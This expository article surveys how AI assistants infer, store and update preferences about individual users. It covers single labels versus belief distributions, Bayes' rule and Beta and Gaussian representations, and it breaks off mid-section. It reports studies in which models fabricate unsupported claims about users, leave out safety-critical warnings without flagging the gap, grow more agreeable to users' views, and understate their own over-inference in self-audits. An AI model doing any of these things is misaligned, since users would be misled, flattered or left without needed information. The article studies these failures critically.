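# Overconfidence and brittleness in AI models of individual users: representing and updating uncertainty about inferred preferences

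## What a model of a user is and what makes it overconfident

A user model is the information an AI system holds about one person and uses to predict or serve what that person wants. Online shops and streaming services have built such models from clicks, ratings and purchases for decades. Chat assistants now build them from conversations too, so a passing remark about dinner or a deadline can affect answers months later. The evidence about any one person is usually limited. A system that draws firm conclusions from a few remarks will often be wrong about its user, who won't be able to tell from its answers that they rest on a guess. Researchers study how a system can record its uncertainty about a person, how it should revise that record as evidence arrives and the person changes, and how it should act while it is still uncertain.

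### Forms of user model

*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) defines a user model by its role in decisions, however it is stored. A stored note has no effect on answers if the system never retrieves it, and it becomes part of the user model only once the system uses it in a decision. The definition has to be this broad because very different things can play this role.

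Written notes are the easiest to inspect. In April 2024, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a list of short "saved memories", such as that the user is travelling to Singapore in July. Such notes become outdated. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an announcement from June 2026, describes a successor, a background process that reads across past chats and rewrites what it has stored as time passes, so that the coming trip is later recorded as a past one. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the system can also use files and connected apps such as Gmail. Users can read and correct a summary of the result, but the summary leaves out some of what the system can use.

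Other systems hold numbers. A reward model is a program that scores candidate answers by how much people would like them, and a personal reward model does this for one person. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, set out the usual construction. For a request x and an answer y,

score = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_Kφ_K(x, y)

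Each φ measures how well the answer does on one style, such as conciseness or formality, and all users share these measures. Each w is the weight one user gives to that style, and the list of these weights is the user model. Because the measures are shared, *LoRe* (Bose et al., 2025) learns only the weights for a new user, from a few examples. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the gap between two answers' scores into the probability that the user prefers the higher-scoring one, 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)). *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) uses the same formula and describes the weights as a record of how much a user cares about each direction.

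Language models also contain user models that nobody wrote down. While a model processes a conversation, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and some of these encode its estimate of what the user is like, which may be wrong. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, to find approximate representations of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status inside an open chatbot. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) showed that editing such representations changes what the user gets. Changing the inferred income from middle to low moved the model's travel suggestions toward cheaper options. In Llama-3.1-8B, the edits flipped 78% of the model's multiple-choice answers about the user, against 13% for random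 edits of the same size.

### Mara and the basic terms

Suppose an assistant has to choose between a brief and a detailed answer each time a user named Mara asks it something. After a long reply about train connections, she types "shorter, please".

The assistant needs to know the user's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y". "Mara likes brief answers" is incomplete because it leaves out what she likes them better than, and for which questions.

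Evidence is anything the system observes that is more probable under one account of her preference than under another. Her remark is evidence because it fits a lasting taste for brevity, but it also fits a small screen, a train about to leave, or a reply that was padded. *Not Yet in the Profile* (Kim, Shah and Wang, 2026) describes a similar case from book ratings. A fantasy fan gives a fantasy drawing guide three stars out of five, which looks like waning interest in fantasy. The same reader then gives a fantasy novel five stars and another drawing guide three, showing that the first low rating was about drawing guides.

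Kim and colleagues also counted how often such signals mislead. In their book data, when users gave a low rating to a genre they usually rate highly, they rated it four or more again within ten interactions in 64% of cases, compared with 78% after a high rating. A low rating is therefore weak evidence that a user's taste has changed.

A system can store its conclusion as a single label or as a belief distribution. A single label, such as "prefers brief answers", is one value with no estimate of how likely it is to be right. A belief distribution is a set of possible preferences, each with a probability. For Mara, the set might contain "brief", "detailed" and "depends on the question".

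A user model can produce probabilities without being a belief distribution. For example, a personal reward model with one fixed set of weights uses the Bradley–Terry formula to give a probability for every choice, but it doesn't record how well the evidence supports those weights. Lee and colleagues object that fixed weights treat every user as equally certain, whether the user's choices all favor one style or are spread across several. A distribution can also be discarded after it is obtained. Holmov and colleagues obtained a full distribution over the possible values of each attribute, then trained their linear probes to predict only the most probable value. A designer who passed on only the probes' output would be passing on a single label for each attribute.

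### Overconfident and brittle are different faults

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so claims made with 80% confidence are true 80% of the time. It is overconfident if it is right less often than its stated or implied confidence would predict. A single label such as "prefers brief answers" has no stated confidence, but the assistant's behavior can imply one. If the assistant records that label for Mara and shortens every reply to her from then on, its behavior implies near-certainty, and it is fair to judge it by that standard.

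Brittleness means failing badly when the context, the evidence or the person changes a little, and recovering slowly or not at all. Brittleness and overconfidence can occur separately, but they often occur together because a system that treats its inferences as certain has no reason to check them for errors.

Suppose an assistant serves many people, and the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true 80% of the time. One in five of those claims is still wrong, and calibration doesn't limit which users the errors affect, so they may cluster among people whose circumstances have just changed. For example, Mara starts planning her mother's move into a care home and now wants everything spelled out, but for a week the assistant keeps giving her two-line replies. These errors barely change the average over all users, so the model remains calibrated overall even though it is wrong about Mara every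 day that week.

An assistant can also be unsure and robust. If it has almost no idea what Mara wants, it can open each reply with a two-sentence answer and put the detail underneath. That serves her tolerably whether she prefers brief or detailed replies, and if she complains, the assistant can change its next reply.

### What "60% brief" can mean

Suppose the user model gives "brief" a probability of 60%. That number could apply to three different situations, which we can tell apart by imagining that we watch Mara for another year.

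In one case, Mara has a firm preference, but the system has not seen enough of her to know it. The 60% then reflects epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of evidence and shrinks as relevant evidence arrives. A year of observation would push the figure close to 0% or 100%.

Or Mara may want brief answers on six occasions out of ten and detailed ones on the other four. This is variability, a real difference in what one person wants from one occasion to the next. Even a perfect estimate of how often she wants brevity would be 60%, and another year of the same observations wouldn't change it. Information about each occasion might improve the predictions, though. If she wants brevity on her phone and detail at her desk, much of the apparent variation is a preference that depends on circumstances.

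Mara may also have no settled preference. Decision theory often assumes that a person can rank any two options, an assumption called completeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people often lack complete preferences and do not need them. For example, someone who knows that she likes A best of five things can leave the other four unranked. A person can fill some gaps in her preferences in only one way, typically when she just lacks information. She could fill others in several ways, and she may never fill some. Mara may never have thought about the length of answers. If the assistant asks, she will say something, but a differently worded question might get a different reply. In that case, the 60% is at best a forecast of what she would say.

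Published methods do not always distinguish these sources of uncertainty. Lee and colleagues, for example, trace uncertainty about a user to both scarce data and diverse preferences, and either can produce the same uncertainty estimate. The right response depends on the source. If the system simply lacks information about Mara, asking her one more question may resolve the uncertainty. Another question helps little if her preferences vary, and if she has no settled view, it may create the preference that the designer hoped to discover.

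### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule states how a belief distribution should change when evidence arrives. Some of its core ideas go back to a 1763 paper by Thomas Bayes, and they underlie the branch of philosophy that *Bayesian Epistemology*, another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia, surveys: the study of beliefs that come in degrees and of how those degrees ought to respond to evidence. In words, the new probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its old probability multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true. As a formula:

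P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis, such as "Mara prefers brief answers to detailed ones", and E is the evidence, her request "shorter, please". P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability that she would type those words if the hypothesis were true. P(H | E) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence. P(E) is the sum of prior times likelihood over every hypothesis on the list. Dividing by P(E) makes the posteriors sum to one.

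*Bayes, Bayes' Theorem, Bayesian Approach to Philosophy of Science* explains that "prior" and "posterior" are relative to a particular piece of evidence. The posterior after Mara's first remark is therefore the prior for her second.

A remark shifts the distribution to the extent that it is more likely under some hypotheses than others. If Mara would have been just as likely to type "shorter, please" while generally preferring detail, because that one reply was padded, the remark should change nothing. A system that stores a single label skips this comparison and checks only that the remark fits "prefers brief answers".

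The rule also divides probability only among the hypotheses on the list, and more data doesn't remove this limit. Suppose Mara wants brevity on her phone and detail at her desk, but the list contains only "always brief" and "always detailed". The rule will still give them probabilities that sum to one, even though both are false. Statisticians call this misspecification, which means that the true description of the user is missing or the assumed link between preference and behaviour is wrong.

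### What a deployed assistant writes down

The best public look at a real user model comes from Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*. They recruited 80 ChatGPT users, mostly in the United States and Europe, who had obtained their chat histories through the right of access in European data protection law and donated them for research. The histories of 65 of these users contained a total of 2,050 memory entries.

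ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without being asked. Dash and colleagues searched the users' messages for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget", and found an explicit request behind only 84 entries. This search could miss requests that were worded differently, but hardly enough to change the result. They also found that 52% of the entries contained psychological insights about the user, such as emotions, beliefs and intentions. Desires, a category that includes preferences, were the largest group at 73% of these, so about 38% of all entries were claims about what a user wants.

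The third main result from Dash and colleagues is that 84% of the entries draw directly on what the user had said, which is evidence that the assistant was not inventing people's inner lives. But this figure measures overlap in wording between an entry and the user's whole history, including earlier memory entries, and it falls to 47% when the comparison covers only the message that triggered the entry. In a more informative check, the researchers had a language model, GPT-4o, judge how well each entry followed from the history. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the low ratings were probably too harsh, because GPT-4o could not see files that users had uploaded.

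Most of these notes, then, had a traceable basis. The record was much worse in *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), where 12 models wrote personalized content from a few facts about a user and 35–49% of their claims went beyond the evidence, which is called over-inference. However, Dash and colleagues' sample is small, and OpenAI has since rebuilt the feature. OpenAI says good memory requires carrying context forward, following preferences and staying current, but it does not list calibration.

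Basing an entry on the user's words also doesn't guarantee that it is right. One participant wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana". The judge marked that as weakly supported, though the guess is reasonable. None of the entries that Dash and colleagues print includes an estimate of how likely it is to be right. If Mara had been in the study, ChatGPT might well have turned "shorter, please" into "User prefers brief answers". A judge could accept that as a fair paraphrase, but it wouldn't show whether she wants a brief answer tomorrow.

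## Why single labels for people break

Suppose the assistant stores "User prefers brief answers" after Mara's remark. The system may have recorded a guess as a fact. A single answer may combine many such notes, each slightly doubtful. The note may really reflect what people like Mara prefer, or one evening when she was in a hurry. Once the assistant acts on it, Mara stops seeing the long answers she might have liked, so no evidence turns up to correct it. These five failures have different mechanisms, and a better-written label fixes only some of them.

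### Rounding a guess up to a fact

Suppose the evidence gives a 60% chance that Mara prefers brief replies, a 25% chance that her preference depends on the question, and a 15% chance that she prefers detailed replies. A system that stores one label keeps "brief" and shortens every reply, despite a 40% chance that the label is wrong. Because it discarded the other two possibilities, it has no record of what she might want instead when she complains about a two-line answer.

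Rounding a probability to a label also makes it harder to learn from later evidence. Suppose a system labels two users as preferring "brief" over "detailed" answers, based on a probability of 55% for the first and 95% for the second. Each user then does something that is three times as likely from a person who prefers detail as from one who prefers brevity. By Bayes' rule, the probability of preferring brevity drops to 29% for the first user but only to 86% for the second. The assistant should change its behavior only for the first user, but because the stored labels are identical, it has to overwrite both or ignore the new evidence for both.

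Some memory software drops the uncertainty from a remark when it stores it. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that use a language model to rewrite conversations as short stored facts. Given tentative remarks that someone named Alice had become an administrator, both products stored the claim without the hedge every time, while a control that kept each message word for word preserved it.

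The wording made a large difference to decisions. Kwon gave five models a note about Alice, who was not really an administrator and had a lower clearance, and had them rule on access requests. When the note called her an administrator, the models granted every request that an administrator's clearance would cover. When it called her "probably" an administrator, two models granted none, and the other three granted less than half as many. These are small, constructed scenarios from one researcher, and they concern clearances rather than preferences. But the same kind of software writes notes about users' preferences, and dropping "probably" from those notes is likely to do similar damage.

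### Small doubts multiply

One label that is 90% likely to be right seems safe enough. But an assistant that plans Mara's weekend may draw on ten labels at once, covering things like her budget, her diet, how early she gets up and whether she likes museums. If the labels are independent, the probability that all ten are right is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

so about two plans in three rest on at least one mistake. To be 90% sure of all ten, the system would need each label to be right about 99% of the time.

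In practice, labels are rarely independent. Ten labels drawn from one conversation may all be right or all be wrong, depending on whether the system read that conversation correctly. In the extreme case, there is a 90% chance that all ten are right and a 10% chance that all ten are wrong. A list of labels doesn't record how correlated their errors are.

The list of labels also grows as a conversation continues. In a pilot for *The Personalization Mirage*, 12 models each kept a profile of two invented users through eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles grew to an average of 125 inferred attributes. If each were 90% likely to be right, you would expect twelve or thirteen to be wrong. The five models that added attributes fastest removed only 0.4–5% of their existing attributes from one round to the next. GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" in a profile even after the user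 described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun".

The growth proves little, because the pilot covered only two users and the prompt told the models to keep old entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. But the researchers found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because of a contradiction, even though the prompt allowed this.

### Group facts in place of individual evidence

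When a language model has no more evidence about Mara, it can rely on what it has learned about people with her job, age or city. This is a reasonable starting point. If 70% of accountants prefer brief answers, then 70% is a fair prior for an accountant the system knows nothing else about. But writing "prefers brief answers" in her profile is a mistake, because it then looks the same as something she said. That label will be wrong for the 30% of accountants who differ from their group, and it will stay wrong for them.

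*The Personalization Mirage* measured how often models go beyond the evidence, using a benchmark called MirageBench. It contains 150 invented people with 15 attributes each, but each model gets only three facts about a person. One of these people is a software engineer in Seattle who went rock climbing last weekend and has a cat called Pixel. Twelve models did six tasks for every person, including choosing a birthday gift, writing a letter of recommendation and describing the person's home. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, split the answers into 143,616 claims about the user and classified each as grounded in the three facts, a reasonable one-step inference, a stereotype or a fabrication. Stereotypes and fabrications count as over-inference. A human annotator labeled 400 of the claims without seeing Claude's labels, and the two agreed 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference.

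Gemini 3.1 Pro over-inferred least, in 35% of its claims, and Qwen3-8B most, in 49%. The average answer made about 13 claims about the user, and five or six of them lacked support. Over-inference varied more by task than by model, from 27% for the birthday gift to 58% for the description of the home (the paper's abstract gives 59%).

Some of these tasks require invention, however. A model that knows only a stranger's job, hobby and cat has to make up details to describe their flat, and a convincing letter of recommendation needs achievements that the model hasn't been told about. The judge counted such claims as over-inference even when the task required them, so the rates for these tasks are upper bounds. The gift task is a fairer test because a model can base its choice on the hobbies that the user mentioned, but more than one in four claims in that task still had no proper basis.

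Most of the over-inference was fabrication, which averaged 31% of all claims, against about 10% for stereotypes. The benchmark also shows more directly how group facts affect what models infer. A third of the people in it fit the stereotype of their occupation, a third defy it (one is a male kindergarten teacher who knits and lifts weights), and a third do neither. The over-inference rate was 44.8% for people who fit the stereotype, 43.9% for the neutral group and 37.0% for people who defy it. All 12 models over-inferred more about people who fit than about people who don't. Models seem less likely to make a stock guess when given an unusual fact about someone than when given an ordinary one.

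Another problem with group labels is that a model's answers depend on how it learns a user's identity as well as on the identity itself. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (January 2026), Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signaled the user's race through a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement, and measured how much each cue changed the answers compared with giving no cue. The changes correlated at only about 0.66 between different kinds of cue to the same race, but at about 0.98 between different races signaled by the same kind of cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, outcomes for Black users were above those for white users with one cue and below them with another.

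In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six cues in seven models and found much higher correlations than Tonneau and colleagues did, from 0.91 to 0.96. The results conflict less than they seem to, because Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves, which depend mostly on the question, while Tonneau and colleagues correlated the changes that the cues caused. The two studies agree on group differences. Weeber and colleagues found significant differences between groups in only 1 of 24 combinations of task and attribute when the cue was a name in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), but in 20 when the user stated the attribute outright. A system that converts a name or a way of writing into the stored label "woman, over 55" therefore replaces a weak cue with an explicit one, and is likely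 to change its answers more as a result.

### A passing state stored as a trait

Psychologists distinguish traits, which stay fairly stable, from states, which depend on the situation. Mara typed "shorter, please" while she was looking up trains, and her request could reflect either. A memory system that writes one general sentence per remark loses this distinction. *Mem-PAL* (2025), a memory design for chat assistants, prompts a language model to condense a user's experiences into a one-sentence principle of preference, even when there is only one experience.

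*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) found the same thing without such an instruction. A simulated user, chatting about something unrelated, such as organizing a garage, mentioned getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms. Five models then wrote their own memory notes and recorded the remark in 78–100% of cases. GPT-6 Luna's note began "The user gets anxious easily" and left out the occasion.

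In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of what people express is state rather than trait. They took three Reddit posts, each from a different forum, from each of 1,667 people and had GPT-4o score every post on 26 psychological scales, such as neuroticism and attitudes to financial risk. They found that 72–74% of the variation was between posts by the same person, whereas most of it would have been between people if they came across the same everywhere.

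The within-person share is weaker evidence for the effect of context than it looks, because it includes measurement error, which is probably large. The team extracted the scores in two ways, and the two sets of scores for the same scale correlated at only 0.06 on average. The team responds that the scores change with context as psychology would predict. For example, neuroticism scores are higher in posts on a depression forum. This is good evidence that context matters, but it doesn't establish that context explains three-quarters of the variation.

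In *Personas Are Not People*, Harry and Feng (2026), two of the same researchers, make a more general argument. They write about simulated people, but the point applies to user models. A model with a fixed profile can change its answers with the situation, but only in ways that would suit anyone with that profile. It has no record that Mara is terse with colleagues and expansive with her sister, though someone else with the same profile might do the opposite. Harry and Feng prove, under two assumptions, that adding detail to a fixed profile does not solve this. Their alternative stores several states for each person and selects one based on the situation, which is close to a label with conditions attached. They have not yet shown that it works, because the person-specific signal in their tests was near zero for every system.

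Even a true label can lead to a bad answer. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) contains 1,227 pairs of situations. The stored preference and the request are the same in both situations, but the assistant should use the preference in only one. In one pair, the stored preference is for only hand-poured, single-origin coffee, and the user asks what to order at a market stall. In the first situation, the user's wristband has enough credit for the hand-poured coffee, so the assistant should recommend it. In the second, the credit covers only coffee from the self-serve urn, but Claude Opus 5 told the user to skip the urn and get coffee elsewhere later.

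Eight recent models used the preference in both situations in 71–92% of pairs, and gave two suitable answers in only 4–18%. These figures exclude answers that offered an option for each case, which is often sensible when in doubt, so they may understate the models' performance. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes a similar problem with how much an assistant does on its own initiative, since the right amount can differ between a user's work and private life.

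### The label decides what the user sees

If the assistant always gives Mara short answers, it will never see how she reacts to a long one, even if she would welcome the detail. If it gave a detailed reply one time in ten, it would have five observations of her reaction after 50 replies. An assistant that gives only short answers and treats the absence of complaints as approval will grow more confident in a label it has never tested.

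Cahyono measured how often models omit information the user needs, using a benchmark of 100 everyday questions with two or three critical items each. In one, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator during a power cut, and a critical item is the danger of carbon monoxide. With only neutral facts in memory, the five models left out at least one critical item in 4–16% of their answers. Adding the line "Prefers short, simple answers" to the memory raised the range to 12–64%. In 78–96% of the answers with an omission, the model didn't indicate that anything was missing. The models' own notes about the anxious user had a smaller effect, 3 to 14 percentage points, and part of that effect also appeared after the same chat without the remark.

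Most of the increase in missed items comes from the answers being shorter. Across the memory cues that Cahyono compared, answers with a cue missed a critical item 14 points more often than answers without one, but only 3 points more often than uncued answers of the same length. A model can follow the stored preference for short answers and still include the warning. In one test, a model told the user in 23 words to keep the generator at least 20 feet from the house.

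It is not yet known whether such omissions lead people to worse decisions. When another model played the user and made a plan from each answer, its plans were hardly any worse, perhaps because it already had the information the answer left out. AI models also wrote and checked the questions and the critical items, and no domain expert reviewed them.

Profiles narrow advice in a similar way. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with a framework called PRISK in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*. They pooled the models' suggestions for each of 100 open-ended questions into a list of about 20, then marked which ones would be useful to each of 50 profiled users. On average, the models' answers contained 81% of the useful suggestions without any personal information, about 43% with a profile alone, and 40% with a profile and retrieved memories.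 The suggestions that disappeared varied with the user's gender, age and health.

A simple remedy, making GPT-5.4 mini first consider whether the personal information was necessary, raised its score only from 39% to 45%, compared with 87% without personalization. The direction of the profile's effect is more certain than its size, because a regression on 800 answers in the same paper found only a modest effect on this measure. The profiles also had all ten attributes filled in, whereas real profiles have gaps.

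The same mechanism affects opinions. When Wang and colleagues reversed the preference written in a profile, 95% of the models' answers flipped. According to MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, researchers from MIT and Penn State found that over long conversations, personalization features often make a model more agreeable, or more likely to mirror the user's point of view. A user who holds a mistaken view, or whose profile contains one, would then hear fewer objections to it.

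The experiments on Cahyono's benchmark and PRISK show that a label makes a system leave things out of its answers. None of them ran the full loop, in which the user reacts to the narrowed answers and the system updates its label from those reactions. It is therefore an inference that these omissions keep the label from being corrected, but a strong one for any system that learns only from reactions to what it has shown.

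### What a better label can repair

Designers use labels because they need few resources and people can read them. *CarryOn* (2026), a system for robot assistants, keeps each user's preferences in a text file with one line per item, and a new value replaces the old one. It records a preference only if the user states it as a lasting one, as in "always cook 2 eggs from now on". In one test, the same request for a sandwich produced a different plan after the stored diet changed. A user can open such a file, find the wrong line and fix it, which few people would do with a table of 200 probabilities. A label loses almost no information when the user has stated the fact and it rarely changes, as with an allergy.

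Explicit corrections also work well on labels. In one of Kwon's tests, a later message in the same session said that Alice was no longer an administrator. Both memory products then stored her lower clearance, and the agent granted no improper requests.

Better wording would prevent much of the confusion between states and traits. The label "wants short answers about trains when she is traveling" is much harder to misapply than "prefers brief answers". *MemGuard* (2026) sorts each memory into stable facts, dated events and routines, so a hurried evening can be stored as an event. But these details help only if the model uses them. The models that Lu and colleagues tested were given the situation and mostly applied the preference anyway, even under a stricter prompt.

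Better wording only partly prevents rounding. Kwon recommends storing the user's own tentative phrasing, which takes no extra work. But "probably" can mean either 55% or 95%, so the assistant still couldn't tell apart the two users who needed different treatment. Models also interpret hedges inconsistently, and most of those Kwon tested treated a claim marked "reportedly" almost like a plain statement. A numerical probability would be more precise, if the system had a reliable way to estimate it.

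The easiest way to get that number is to have the model assess its own inferences. *The Personalization Mirage* tested this by having each model audit its own answers. The judge tended to find the most over-inference in the models that reported the least. Qwen3-8B reported 13% and the judge found 49%, while Kimi K2.5 reported 58% and the judge found 43%. The rank correlation was −0.60, but it rests on only 12 models, some from the same families. The 95% interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so there may be no relationship. Some models may also apply the categories more strictly than others.

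The audits were more useful for comparing answers from the same model. When one answer had a lot of over-inference and the other had little, the first got the worse audit rating 58–83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. A designer can therefore use self-audits to decide which of a model's answers to check first, but not to choose the most careful model. Even an audit that ranks answers fairly well doesn't give the probability that a particular label is right.

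Fixing the other failures requires a distribution, at least in part. Individual labels, however they are worded, can't record which of them are likely to be wrong together. That takes probabilities over whole descriptions of Mara, such as "in a hurry that week, otherwise likes detail". When a label is guessed from facts about a group, noting the source ("guessed from her job") would keep the guess from being mistaken for something she said. But using it as a prior that her own behavior soon outweighs also requires a record of how strong the guess was. A distribution alone doesn't break the feedback loop, because an assistant can assign "brief" a 60% probability and still answer briefly every time. It does show a 40% chance that "brief" is wrong, which makes an occasional longer answer worth trying.

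## Choosing how to represent uncertainty about a preference

Designers have attached numbers to their guesses about users for almost fifty years. *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) described Grundy, a program that acted as a librarian and recommended novels. Grundy asked new users to describe themselves in a few words, and each word could activate a stereotype, which was a set of likely traits. Each trait had a value and a rating from 0 to 1000 for how much confidence that value deserved. The sports-person stereotype, for example, set the liking for thrills at 5 on a scale from −5 to 5, with a confidence rating of 700. Grundy also stored the reasons for every trait it assigned to each user.

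Those reasons made mistakes easier to repair. In a sample session, a user named John describes himself as Jewish, among other things, and Grundy infers that he is politically liberal and interested in the relationship of man to God. When John turns down a novel about a young woman who nearly becomes a nun, Grundy asks him about its reasons for suggesting the book, starting with the least certain, until he confirms that the religious theme doesn't interest him. It then corrects only that trait.

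In a trial with 23 people, users liked the sound of 72% of the books that Grundy chose with its user model (102 of 141) and 47% of those it chose at random (54 of 114). Some of that gain may come from better descriptions, because Grundy also used the model to decide which features of a book to mention, but mentioned random features of the randomly chosen books.

Rich saw a weakness in the ratings, which could be higher for a trait with less evidence behind it. For example, plenty of evidence may show that half of a group has one trait, while thin evidence suggests that 80% of the group has another. The second trait gets the higher rating. Storing the amount of evidence next to each prediction seemed to require too many computing resources in 1979, so Grundy gave every old value the same fixed weight against new information. Storing the extra number now takes almost no resources, and a designer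 can choose among several ways to do it.

| Representation | Stored for Mara | Enough when | Cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label with confidence and source | "Brief, 60%, inferred" | She stated it and it rarely changes | What she wants if the label is wrong |
| Probabilities over a short list | Brief 60%, depends 25%, detailed 15% | The possibilities are few and known | Anything missing from the list |
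| Beta distribution | Two counts, such as 6 and 4 | The same either-or choice keeps recurring | Why her choice varies |
| Gaussian over weights | An average and a spread for each style | Many styles matter at once | Two separate peaks |
| Mixture | Several Gaussians, each with a probability | People tend to love or hate something | How her wishes depend on the situation |
| One distribution per context | One Beta for phone, one for desk | The system can see the context, and it recurs | Contexts it has rarely seen |
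| Weighted plain-language hypotheses | About five sentences with weights | Nobody could list the possibilities in advance | Dependable probabilities |

### A label with a confidence and a source

The simplest improvement on a bare label is to add a probability and the label's source. Mara's entry might read "prefers brief answers, 60%, inferred from 'shorter, please' during a train search". Three source tags cover most cases: the user stated the preference, the system inferred it from her behavior, or the system guessed it from facts about people like her.

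The tag affects how easily new evidence should change an inference. A few observations of Mara herself should be enough to override a guess based on her job, but one odd click shouldn't override something she said outright. Tags also let a system undo its mistakes. If Mara's sister turns out to have been using the account that evening, the system can find and delete everything it inferred from the session.

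*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) applies this idea to a system that observes what people do on their computers. The system keeps a factual record of its observations and a separate list of plain-language propositions about the user, each with a confidence score. When a friend's wedding invitation appears on the screen, the system assigns a confidence of 1.0 to the proposition that the user is invited, but only 0.4 to the proposition that the user needs to buy or rent a suit, which nothing on the screen mentions.

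A score of 1.0 is risky even for something the system has seen. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can lower a probability of 1, so if the system misread an invitation meant for the user's partner, it could never correct the mistake. A score of 0.99 avoids this problem. The scores also combine the quality and quantity of the evidence in one number, so they are ambiguous in the same way as Rich's ratings.

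This format is enough for stable facts like an allergy, but for Mara's taste in answers, "brief, 60%" leaves out what the other 40% consists of.

### Probabilities over a short list

A short list fills that gap by keeping the alternatives too: "brief" at 60%, "depends on the question" at 25% and "detailed" at 15%.

Each entry has to make predictions, or evidence can't change its probability. "Depends on the question" is useless until the designer specifies which questions call for brevity. The list also grows quickly when it covers several traits together. Ten yes-or-no traits produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible descriptions of a person, and a system needs all of them to record every way its errors could be related. In practice, a designer can keep only the few descriptions that would change how the assistant acts.

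### A Beta distribution over how often she wants it

If Mara sometimes wants brief answers and sometimes detailed ones, the system has to learn the rate at which she wants brief ones. A Beta distribution describes uncertainty about a rate with two numbers, a and b. The system can start from Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It then adds one to a whenever she wants a brief answer and one to b whenever she wants a detailed one.

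mean = a / (a + b)

standard deviation = √( ab / ((a + b)² (a + b + 1)) )

After five brief requests and three detailed ones from Mara, the system holds Beta(6, 4). After 59 brief requests and 39 detailed ones, it holds Beta(60, 40). Both distributions have a mean of 0.60, so they give the same forecast for her next request, but their standard deviations are about 0.15 and 0.05. The probability that Mara wants brevity more often than not is 75% with the smaller sample and 98% with the larger one.

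If she unexpectedly asks for detail three times in a row, the distributions become Beta(6, 7) and Beta(60, 43), with means of 0.46 and 0.58. The probability that she usually wants brevity falls from 75% to 39% in the first case, but only from 98% to 95% in the second. A system that had stored only "60% brief" could not tell these cases apart.

The Beta distribution also separates variability from epistemic uncertainty. Its mean describes how Mara's wishes vary, and its spread describes how uncertain the system is about that rate. It can also represent someone who probably has a firm preference that the system hasn't discovered yet. For example, Beta(0.6, 0.4) also has a mean of 0.60, but its probability is concentrated near 0 and 1, and a single request for detail lowers the mean to 0.30.

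This representation requires storing only two numbers per preference. Its main drawback is that the distribution treats all occasions alike, so a preference that depends on circumstances looks like random variation.

### A Gaussian over preference weights

An answer can be brief, formal, warm and well sourced at once, and a personal reward model represents how Mara trades off these qualities by giving each one a weight. A separate Beta for each quality wouldn't show those trade-offs. To represent uncertainty about the weights, a designer can replace each fixed weight with a Gaussian (a bell curve), which has a mean and a spread. Eight qualities then need 16 numbers, or 44 if the system also tracks which errors in the weights tend to occur together.

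Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) applied a version of this to language models in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. They were responding to a problem with reward models that learn from all users' choices together. If half the users want detailed answers and half want concise ones, such a model scores both kinds about equally and suits neither group. In a simulated maze where users wanted a robot to go to one of two places, a robot trained on the averaged scores went to the wrong place.

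Variational preference learning uses two neural networks. The first, an encoder, reads a few of a user's past choices and outputs a Gaussian over a hidden list of numbers that represents that user. The second scores answers using a list drawn from that Gaussian. Training rewards correct predictions of the user's choices and penalizes Gaussians that differ greatly from a prior shared across users. "Variational" means that the encoder approximates a posterior that would take too long to compute exactly.

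With two synthetic users, one who cared about helpfulness and one who cared about honesty, the method correctly predicted 75% of choices on pairs where they disagreed, compared with 50% for a single shared model. With four users, the figures were 61% and 53%. The method still outperformed the shared model when Poddar and colleagues reversed a quarter of the answers that described the user, but not when they reversed half, which left no information in the answers. These results are sensible, but every user was synthetic, because large realistic datasets of differing preferences did not exist at the time.

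In later tests by Lee and colleagues, variational preference learning was less accurate than a single shared model in all six settings. They point to posterior collapse, a known fault in which the encoder gives nearly the same Gaussian to every user and the scoring network learns to ignore it. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) contains a useful check for this fault. The researchers reversed every choice a user had made and ran the encoder again. In a working model, the mean moved to its mirror image while the spread stayed the same. If the mean barely moves, the encoder has not learned the direction of the user's preferences, and its Gaussian does not measure uncertainty about them.

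### Variational Reward Factorization

Lee and colleagues' own method, Variational Reward Factorization, lets users with few recorded choices borrow from everyone else. It has four steps.

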